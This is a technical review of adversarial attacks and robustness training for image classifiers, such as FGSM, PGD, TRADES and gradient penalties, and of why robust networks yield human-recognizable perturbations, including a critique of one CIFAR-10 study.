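# The trade-off between adversarial robustness and the human-recognizability of adversarial perturbations

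## Adversarial perturbations, robust models and what people see in them

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those pixels, chosen to make the classifier make a mistake. Researchers can train a classifier to resist such perturbations, and this training also changes how the perturbations look.

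Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, show the effect with one photograph of a bird. They trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. One network had ordinary training and the other trained on adversarial perturbations. They then used the same procedure with both networks, altering the photograph to push each network towards the class "ship" under larger and larger limits on the size of the change. The ordinary network produced a noisy bird, while a ship gradually appeared with the adversarially trained one.

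Recognizability is the degree to which people see the target class in the perturbed image. Helland and VanHoudnos prefer this term to "interpretability" because people can see a ship in the perturbation without understanding how the network reaches its decisions. The question is whether recognizability keeps increasing with robustness or declines past some point.

Helland and VanHoudnos suggest "a potential trade-off between robustness and human-recognizability", but the evidence they cite is that less robust models gave less recognizable perturbations, so the two properties rose together. The practical conflict they have in mind is that an organisation with sensitive training images may want a robust model and may also want that model not to reveal what the images looked like.

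### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

Let x be an image (a long list of pixel values), y its true class and θ the network's weights. The network turns x into scores that are positive and sum to one, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the true class. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the score for y, so a score of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over the training images.

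Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the pixels, which is called the input gradient, ∇ₓL. It has one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Since the input gradient has the same shape as the image, people can display it as a picture and judge whether it looks like anything.

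An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each one by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would allow that perturbation, but also an obvious change to a few pixels and none to the rest.

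An untargeted attack looks for any error, and so makes the loss for the true class as large as possible:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

A targeted attack picks a wrong class t, such as "ship", and makes the loss for that class as small as possible:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, t)

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so a reported robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

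Adversarial perturbations against ordinary networks look like noise but affect the networks differently. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is far from the image in most random directions but very close in a few. Using the input gradient to find those few directions takes little computation.

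### From one gradient step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from the observation that many invisible changes to a linear model's input can add up to a large change in its output. If the model's score is the weighted sum w·x, a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. When no entry of η may exceed ε in magnitude, the score increases most if every entry has magnitude ε and the same sign as its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score then rises by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

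A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image its loss is roughly so, and the input gradient plays the part of the weights. FGSM therefore takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a strong network at the time, by shifting each pixel by at most 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store.

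They also tried the method on logistic regression, a linear model for which FGSM gives the exact worst case. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. Although the model was very simple and fitted an easy task well, they remark that the perturbation was "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having to do with 3s and 7s.

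FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance to the edge of the budget. In a deep network the gradient can change along the way, and projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for this by taking many short steps. For an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
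3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region: clip each value to within ε of its original, and keep it a valid pixel value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

A targeted attack steps in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class. With an ℓ2 budget, the step uses the gradient rescaled to a fixed length instead of the gradient's sign.

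PGD can still miss the worst perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. These results are good evidence that PGD is a demanding test, but they cannot rule out rare, much worse perturbations that gradient methods fail to reach.

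### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over training images and their labels. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network does well even on the attacked images. In practice, a program runs PGD on each batch of images, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights on the perturbed batch. It attacks the next batch using the updated weights, so the attacks adapt as the network improves.

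Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps and seven PGD steps per image. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for their wide network after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. All three attacks had the same budget, so these results differ only because some attacks searched more thoroughly, and the lowest figure is the appropriate one to report as robust accuracy.

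### Human-aligned gradients

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) is best known for a theorem on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but it also examines what robust networks respond to. It shows the input gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reduced to a few broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". The ordinary networks' gradients had no coherent pattern, while those of the robust networks followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. Tsipras and colleagues only scaled and clipped the gradients for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get anything similar from ordinary networks.

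They then ran PGD with much larger budgets than in training, except on MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm, where the budget was 0.3 in both cases. The ℓ2 budget rose from 0.314 in training to 4.7 for viewing on CIFAR-10, and from 1 to 40 on the reduced ImageNet. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 budget of 40 allows a typical change of about a tenth of the brightness range at every value, which anyone would notice. Although the attack was untargeted, meaning that no particular class was set as the goal, the images from the robust networks took on features of some other class, and people could often mistake them for members of it. The images from the ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

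A large-budget perturbation of this kind is a probe rather than a way to evade notice. Once the picture really looks like a ship, a classifier that outputs "ship" has arguably made no mistake. Tsipras and colleagues make the related point that no network could be trained to keep its original answer for every perturbation within a budget this large, because the true class can change.

Some defences only make the gradient useless to attackers, so attacks that rely on it fail even though the network is as fragile as before. The images also make it less likely that adversarial training works this way, because following the gradient led steadily to pictures of other classes.

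Tsipras and colleagues reason that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to tiny pixel changes that people also ignore, which brings it closer to human vision. That explains why some noise-like directions drop out, but not by itself why the remaining directions should produce a recognizable bird or ship, and they call their experiments exploratory. Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked in 2014 that adversarial training made a network's weights "significantly more localized and interpretable". Tsipras and colleagues also credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with finding earlier, on digits and other characters, that a penalty on the input gradient gives more human-aligned gradients and targeted perturbations that resemble the target class.

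### Three phenomena under one name

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) gave the subject its usual term, "perceptually-aligned gradients", in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* Later authors used the term in different senses. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) separate three phenomena that the literature had treated as one.

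In the narrow sense, a perceptually aligned gradient is an input gradient that highlights features people find relevant to the class, whereas an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. This sense concerns only the effect of a tiny change at one image. Tsipras and colleagues observed this property in single gradients, and *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) uses the term in this sense.

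**Image synthesis by following gradients.** The evidence here is an image produced by many steps, with the gradient recomputed at each one, and it may be far from any natural image. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to one class and ran targeted PGD towards that class. The results looked like realistic members of the class, although the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. On the Inception Score, a common automatic measure of image quality, they scored higher than images from BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time (259 against 233). On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, they did much worse (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues give a plausible reason. Their images are themselves adversarial examples, which often fool other networks,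 and the Inception Score is higher for images that another network classifies with confidence. A high automatic score is therefore weak evidence that people would recognize the image.

Kaur and colleagues used the term for this synthesis effect and showed that it does not depend on adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many copies of the image with random noise added. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 40, the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one both produced images with coherent features of the target class, but an ordinary network did not. As the noise was made stronger, the images tended to change from scattered fragments of the target object to a single whole one. Stronger noise also makes a smoothed network more robust and less accurate, so recognizability improved with robustness within the range they tried.

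**Sharper maps after averaging over noise.** Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, worked with ordinary networks and wanted clearer pictures of which pixels matter to a prediction. They added random noise to an image many times, computed the gradient of the class score for each copy, and averaged:

average map = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓS(x + noiseᵢ), for i from 1 to n

S is the score of the class in question. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and they saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They suspect that the raw gradient is noisy because it fluctuates with very small changes to the image. They found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply along a path between two images that look identical to a person, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly.

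SmoothGrad is linked to robustness because averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the gradient of the averaged score. It therefore shows the gradient of a smoothed classifier but leaves the original classifier no less fragile. Kaur and colleagues estimated their gradients the same way, using 20 noisy copies at each step.

### Ways of measuring recognizability

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with, and the same difficulty runs through the whole subject. Researchers use four kinds of evidence about images and gradients:

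- **Inspection by eye:** the researchers look at the images and describe them, usually knowing the target class already.
- **Human trials:** people who have not been told the target class say what they see.
- **Similarity to a generative model's gradient:** a program compares the classifier's input gradient with that of a model trained to produce natural images, as Srinivas and colleagues do.
- **Pixel-removal tests:** a program deletes pixels in the order of importance that the gradient gives them and records how the classifier's output changes, which tests the gradient's fidelity to the model and not its appearance to people.

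## How smoothness regularisation makes a classifier robust

A classifier resists small perturbations when its output changes slowly as the image changes. Smoothness regularisation is any training term or constraint that has this effect. Helland and VanHoudnos show that adversarial training and a related method called TRADES are both approximately equivalent to adding a smoothness term, even though the formula for adversarial training contains none. A regulariser's strength depends on the size of the added term and how far from the image the approximation holds.

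### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Close to an image x, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Only the last term depends on δ, so the attack inside adversarial training makes that term as large as it can. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best δ is the FGSM step, and the term equals ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values (its ℓ1 norm). With an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along the gradient, and the term equals ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. For an ℓp budget in general,

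max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of δ·∇ₓL = ε‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓq norm is the dual norm of the ℓp norm. (In their main text, Helland and VanHoudnos divide by the ℓq norm in the formula for the best δ. It should be the ℓp norm, as in their appendix. With an ℓ∞ budget, the slip would make the step too small by a factor equal to the number of pixel values.) Putting the result back into the training objective gives

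min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖_q ]

Training lowers the ordinary loss by positioning the decision boundary so that the training images fall on the correct side, but this loss doesn't limit how steeply the output changes near those images. The smoothness penalty flattens the output around them.

The penalty would be useless on its own, since a network that gives every image the same output has zero gradient everywhere. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) examines the related case of networks whose Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel) is zero at the data. The class scores then differ only by constant offsets. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits these offsets, and the classifier performs worse.

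Many training programs mix clean and attacked images instead of using only attacked ones. For an equal mix, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derive the same penalty with weight ε/2 in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They also found experimentally that explicit gradient penalties and training on attacked images had closely matching effects, which supports the expansion for small budgets.

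### One strong weight and many weak ones

A linear model with 100 inputs shows how the norm matters. Suppose that one input has a weight of 1, the other 99 have weights of 0.1, and a positive score means the correct class. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can move every input by 0.1 in the harmful direction, so the score moves by

0.1 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 1.09

The strong weight contributes 0.10 of this and the weak weights contribute 0.99. An ℓ2 change of 0.1 moves the score by at most

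0.1 × √(1 + 99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14

Here the strong weight accounts for about half of the movement.

The ℓ∞ budget allows larger perturbations than the ℓ2 budget, since moving all 100 inputs by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1. An ℓ2 budget of 1 could move the score by 1.41, more than the ℓ∞ attack does. Helland and VanHoudnos's remark that the ℓ∞ adversary has the strongest smoothing effect therefore holds only if ε is the same number in both norms. After rescaling, the two penalties still differ in which weights they suppress.

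An ℓ∞ attack leads to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is 10.9 here. Reducing any weight by a small amount lowers this norm by the same amount, whether the weight is 1 or 0.1. Training therefore keeps a weight only if each unit of it lowers the ordinary loss by more than it raises the penalty. Many weak weights don't lower the loss enough, and the penalty pushes them down with constant force until they reach zero. An ℓ2 penalty pushes on each weight in proportion to its size, so the push is ten times weaker on a weak weight than on the strong one and fades as the weight shrinks.

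Removing all 99 weak weights would cut the worst ℓ∞ movement from 1.09 to 0.10, but the worst ℓ2 movement only from 0.14 to 0.10. The weak inputs may still be useful together for classification, and losing them is one way robustness can reduce accuracy. In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights and varies between images, so the ℓ1 penalty acts against faint sensitivities spread over many pixels.

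### TRADES and the local Lipschitz constant

TRADES, introduced in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a separate penalty for changes in the output. Let f(x) be the list of class scores:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not use the label, so it discourages changes in the output even when the original prediction is wrong.

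The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its slope there is zero and the first-order term of the expansion disappears. The second-order term is

KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ≈ ½ Σₖ (∇ₓfₖ·δ)² / fₖ

The sum runs over all classes, whereas the gradient penalty uses only the true class. In matrix form, it is the squared length of F^½Jδ, where J is the Jacobian with one row for each class, and F is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/fₖ. F is the Fisher information of the class scores, a statistical measure of how much a small change in each score matters. With the worst δ in the budget, the whole penalty becomes

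(βε²/2) · ‖F^½J‖²_{p→2}

The norm ‖A‖_{p→2} is the greatest ℓ2 length that the matrix A can give to a vector whose ℓp length is 1.

The linear model gives a check on this approximation. If there are two classes and the logistic function turns the score into the probability p of the correct class, the sum reduces to ½p(1 − p)(w·δ)². For an image on the decision boundary (p = 0.5) and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1, the formula gives 0.149, close to the exact divergence of 0.142. When p is 0.99, the formula gives about 0.006 and the exact worst value is about 0.009. The TRADES penalty is therefore largest for images near the boundary.

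This penalty also limits the local Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change per unit of input change near a given input. Every class score fₖ is below one, so multiplying the rows of J by 1/√fₖ can only make them longer, and therefore ‖Jv‖₂ ≤ ‖F^½Jv‖₂ for any direction v. If ‖F^½J‖_{p→2} is at most L everywhere in a ball around the image, the outputs for any two images in the ball differ by at most L times the distance between them. Helland and VanHoudnos require the norm to be at most L/√K, where K is the number of classes, but this argument makes the factor √K unnecessary.

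The bound is conditional, and training with TRADES does not certify that it holds. TRADES penalises an average over training images without checking every point in a ball around each image.

Three other statements in their analysis need correcting:

- For an ℓ2 budget, they equate ‖F^½J‖_{2→2} with the largest eigenvalue of JᵀFJ. The eigenvalue equals the square of that norm, as their own proof has it.
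- To save computation, they replace the norm with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) and call this an upper bound for any p of 2 or more. That is correct for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞. A one-row matrix containing the 100 weights above has an ∞→2 norm of 10.9 and a Frobenius norm of only 1.41. On CIFAR-10, the squared Frobenius norm needs a factor of 3,072 to guarantee an upper bound. They used it without that factor against ℓ∞ attacks, so their penalty may be much weaker than the one it approximates.
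- They claim that the Lipschitz bound also covers the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Softmax does not increase distances, so slowly changing logits give slowly changing probabilities. The reverse does not follow, because logits can change steeply while the probabilities stay close to zero and one.

### What makes a regulariser weaker

In the formulas, a smaller penalty weight or a smaller ε weakens the regularisation. The penalty shrinks in proportion to its weight. Halving ε halves the gradient penalty but divides the approximate TRADES penalty by four.

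A penalty can also be weak because it describes the loss only near the image. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) derives a bound on the error of the first-order expansion. If the input gradient changes by at most M per unit of ℓ2 distance, the standard form of this bound is ½M‖δ‖₂², where δ is the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full 8/255 at every value (an ℓ2 norm of 1.74), the error could reach 1.5M. Where the gradient changes quickly (high curvature), a small gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget.

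*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives an example of this limit. The method replaces the inner attack with a penalty on a few directions, which it recomputes at every step without input gradients. For images with 784 pixel values, these directions spanned only seven dimensions, but removing them from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect. Networks trained this way matched the robust accuracy of three-step adversarial training for perturbation budgets up to 0.02, and of forty-step training up to 0.012. Multi-step training did better at larger budgets, eventually by a substantial margin.

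Adversarial training can have the same weakness if its attack takes only one step, as FGSM does. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM and tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, one of which uses no gradients. With a budget of 2/255, clean accuracy was 90.8% and robust accuracy was 74.7%. At 4/255, clean accuracy was 87.9% and robust accuracy was 61.6%. At 8/255, clean accuracy was still 84.9%, but robust accuracy was zero.

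In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy under a one-step attack approaches 100% during training while its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses. The loss has become so curved that the FGSM step no longer produces a harmful perturbation, so training on FGSM images does little to flatten the loss elsewhere.

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, found a milder form of this in multi-step training. They start from the second-order expansion:

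L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ ∇ᵢL δᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ∇²ᵢⱼL δᵢδⱼ

A perturbation cannot always make every term in the loss's Taylor expansion positive. Suppose the loss rises with each of two pixel values but their mixed second derivative is negative. Raising both pixels makes the two gradient terms positive but the mixed term negative, and no other change to the pixels makes all three positive. An attack must therefore trade some terms against others, and a weak attack does this poorly when the loss surface is curved. Training on its perturbations then puts a smaller penalty on the derivatives that a stronger attack would use.

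Li and Spratling measured an attack's effectiveness as the ratio of the loss increase it caused to the increase caused by 50-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, effectiveness declined during adversarial training as curvature grew, and in separate tests it fell more sharply for FGSM than for ten-step PGD. They then trained a robust network for one epoch on perturbations they had weakened by shrinking them or reversing some of their signs. The weaker the perturbations, the more curved the loss became. Greater curvature therefore weakens the attack, which in turn allows curvature to grow further.

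By the end of training, the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient on test images was 276 for an ordinary network, 48 for one trained with a noisy version of FGSM and 31 for one trained with ten-step PGD. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack still fell late in training, from a peak of 46.5% to a final 40.4%. Adding a penalty on changes in the logits between clean and attacked images raised the final accuracy to 45.1%.

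### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradient fails to lead an attack to harmful perturbations that exist within the budget. Catastrophic overfitting causes it through curvature in the loss, but the loss can also mask the gradient by becoming almost flat where the network is very confident.

The linear model shows how this can happen. For an image with a score of 1, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient is (1 − p) × 10.9, or about 2.9. Multiplying all the weights by 20 raises the score to 20 and brings p within about two billionths of one, so the gradient's norm falls to about 0.0000005. The model is no more robust, because the same ℓ∞ change of 0.1 still reverses the prediction. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and would still work in exact arithmetic, but a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds p to one and the gradient to zero, so the attack has no sign to use. The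 small loss gradient also makes the gradient penalty small, even though the logits are steeper.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) contains what looks like a real case of small gradients without robustness. Ten-step PGD fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on all but 0.25% of images. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so PGD had probably failed because the gradient was so small. A low gradient norm is therefore not enough evidence of robustness unless stronger and more varied attacks have also failed.

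### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Earlier researchers had tried penalising the input gradient directly, but none had come close to the robustness of adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest form of the penalty, adding the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at unmodified images to the ordinary loss. They used a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, already trained on ImageNet, and an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 4/255. Their penalty had a weight of 1.5ε relative to the ordinary loss, not far from the weight of ε that the expansion gives.

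The penalised network had a clean accuracy of 77.8% and a robust accuracy of 51.6% under AutoAttack. Three-step adversarial training from the same starting point gave 77.2% and 56.1%. The penalty therefore achieved about 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy without training on attacked images. Ordinary training gave 84.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

The two robust networks were only 1.2 points apart at a budget of 2/255 and 0.4 points apart at 1/255, though adversarial training at those smaller budgets might have done better. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, robust accuracy rose to 52.5% and clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%.

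Training with the penalty was also faster than adversarial training. Each batch took 1.85 seconds, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. Most of the extra computation over ordinary training comes from double backpropagation, which first computes the input gradient and then differentiates that gradient's norm with respect to the weights.

This second differentiation explains why the choice of activation function mattered so much. An activation function is the simple nonlinear rule that a network applies to each internal value. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The input gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps too, and its derivative gives no information about them. GELU and SiLU are similar functions with a rounded corner. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put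 each function into the same ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and trained it both ways:

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by at least 23 points under the gradient penalty but by less than two under adversarial training. Adversarial training measures the loss at perturbed images and does not need to differentiate the input gradient. Training with the penalty also required an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, so earlier failures may have had more than one cause.

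Later research also treats smooth activations as important, though none of it repeats this comparison. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses GELU because a penalty on second derivatives vanishes almost everywhere in a ReLU network. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends and measured robust accuracy after adversarial training. For three training methods, including TRADES, robust accuracy peaked when the function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. They trained only one network for each setting. Their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so it doesn't show whether the loss became flatter around each image.

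### Where the remaining gap comes from

At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers had almost the same gradient and curvature. Both had an average gradient ℓ2 norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The average largest curvature was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, but around a million with ordinary training. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each clean image towards its attacked version, the penalised network's gradient and curvature grew faster than the adversarially trained network's. The penalty acts only at the clean image, whereas adversarial training also flattens the loss farther away.

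They also applied the penalty at attacked images, which gave a robust accuracy of 56.5%, slightly above that of adversarial training. But that network started from the adversarially trained one, so the result is weak evidence of how robust the penalty alone could make a network.

Gradient masking is an obvious worry with a method that makes gradients small, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for it in several ways:

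- Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's attacks increased their success rate by only 0.02%.
- Perturbations made against the adversarially trained network left the penalised network 63.6% accurate, whereas 100-step PGD on its own gradients reduced it to 54%. If its gradients had been misleading, the borrowed perturbations would probably have done more damage.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, as it should when an attack is working.

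These checks make masking an unlikely explanation for the result, though they do not rule out a stronger attack. A network of the same kind did collapse when trained with FGSM. At one point, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD.

### Steering gradients towards edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that robust networks had larger gradients along image edges, while ordinary networks had larger gradients in flat areas. The correlation between log gradient size and log edge strength was about +0.56 for the robust networks and −0.45 for the ordinary one. To test whether this pattern helps produce robustness, they trained a network to align its gradients with edges, without penalising the gradients' size.

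For each training image, the program computed an edge map from the local changes in brightness. It picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network gave a high probability, and computed the gradient of that class's pre-softmax score. A training term rewarded similarity in direction between this gradient and the edge map. The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, a little over 60% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

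They conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but two failed variants make this doubtful. When they aligned the loss gradient with the edges, training made no progress. When they aligned only the gradient's absolute size at each pixel, training succeeded and the maps followed the edges, but the network was not robust. The gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which the absolute values concealed. The version that produced a robust network had gradients that were smooth as well as edge-like, and it may also have made them smaller, although the training term did not require it.

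## An experiment comparing strong and weak smoothness regularisers

If smoothness regularisation makes networks robust and their adversarial perturbations recognizable, stronger regularisation should increase both effects. Helland and VanHoudnos tested this on eight networks, ranging from one with no defence to one whose smoothness penalty overwhelmed the rest of its training.

They expected recognizable perturbations to need both a well-placed decision boundary and smoothness. A well-placed boundary (they call its position "orientation") makes the input gradient point towards regions where images of the target class are common. Smoothness should keep an attack that takes many small steps from getting stuck before it reaches those regions.

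### The eight networks

All eight networks were ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10 for 15 epochs (passes through the training set) from the same random starting weights. Defences that needed a perturbation budget used 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

One network was trained in the ordinary way, and another with defensive distillation. This method first trains a "teacher" network with its logits divided by a large number called the temperature (here 100), which makes its class scores more even. A second network then learns to copy these softened scores. Helland and VanHoudnos count the distilled network as undefended because Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that distillation does not stop adversarial perturbations.

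One network had the ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, which approximates adversarial training, with β = 64. Another had the Frobenius-norm version of the approximate TRADES penalty, called the Fisher penalty below, with β = 1.

Three more networks were trained directly against attacks (min-max training), one each with FGSM, seven-step PGD, and TRADES with β = 6. The last network used TRADES with β = 10,000.

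Helland and VanHoudnos measured robustness with 50-step untargeted PGD, restarting it up to ten times when it failed, at budgets from zero to 50/255. To see what each network responded to, they started from random noise and ran targeted PGD towards each class for 2,048 steps of 2/255, with no limit on the total change. Since 128 such steps can take a pixel value from black to white, this allowed more than enough change to turn the noise into a picture. For a given class, the attacks on all the networks started from the same noise.

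### What the attack drew

The two undefended networks had the highest clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy fell to zero at small budgets. The min-max networks had lower clean accuracy, and their accuracy declined slowly as the budget grew. The two penalised networks were between these groups in robustness and had the lowest clean accuracy.

| Training | Robustness | Images from targeted PGD |
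|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Very low | Close to the starting noise; a bird and a ship identifiable once the target is known |
| Defensive distillation | Very low | Patterns, mostly too vague to identify the class |
| Gradient penalty | Intermediate | Recognizable parts, such as tyres, antlers and a mast |
| Fisher penalty | Intermediate | Scattered versions of the same kinds of parts |
| FGSM | High | Recognizable objects, including a striking dog |
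| PGD | High | Recognizable objects, including a striking deer and truck |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Highest | Less recognizable than with FGSM or PGD |
| TRADES, β = 10,000 | Constant output | Nothing recognizable |

Across the first six rows, the more robust groups gave the more recognizable images. The two TRADES networks break the pattern.

With β = 6, TRADES gave the most robust network that could still classify, slightly ahead of PGD and FGSM, but its images were less recognizable than theirs. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that a method with a separate smoothness penalty needs a more careful choice of β. That is possible, but they tried no other moderate value, so the experiment doesn't show whether the images were less recognizable because β was badly chosen or because the network was more robust.

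With β = 10,000, the network classified every image as a ship. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy", which introduced TRADES, had predicted this kind of collapse for two classes. No perturbation can change the network's prediction, but its robust accuracy is 10% at every perturbation budget because one test image in ten is a ship. Its gradient was close to zero and unrelated to the classes, so it gave the attack no useful direction.

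### Whether smoothness is sufficient

In their introduction, Helland and VanHoudnos say that smoothness regularisation is sufficient for recognizable perturbations. The constant classifier is a counterexample, because it is as smooth as a network can be and its perturbations show nothing recognizable. In their abstract and conclusion, they make the more careful claim that smoothness is sufficient when combined with a well-oriented boundary.

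This version is hard to test because they never measure orientation, and they use the word in two ways. In their theory, ordinary training only orients the boundary, but in their experiment they describe the ordinary network as neither smooth nor oriented. If the only sign of good orientation is that the images look right, the claim is nearly circular.

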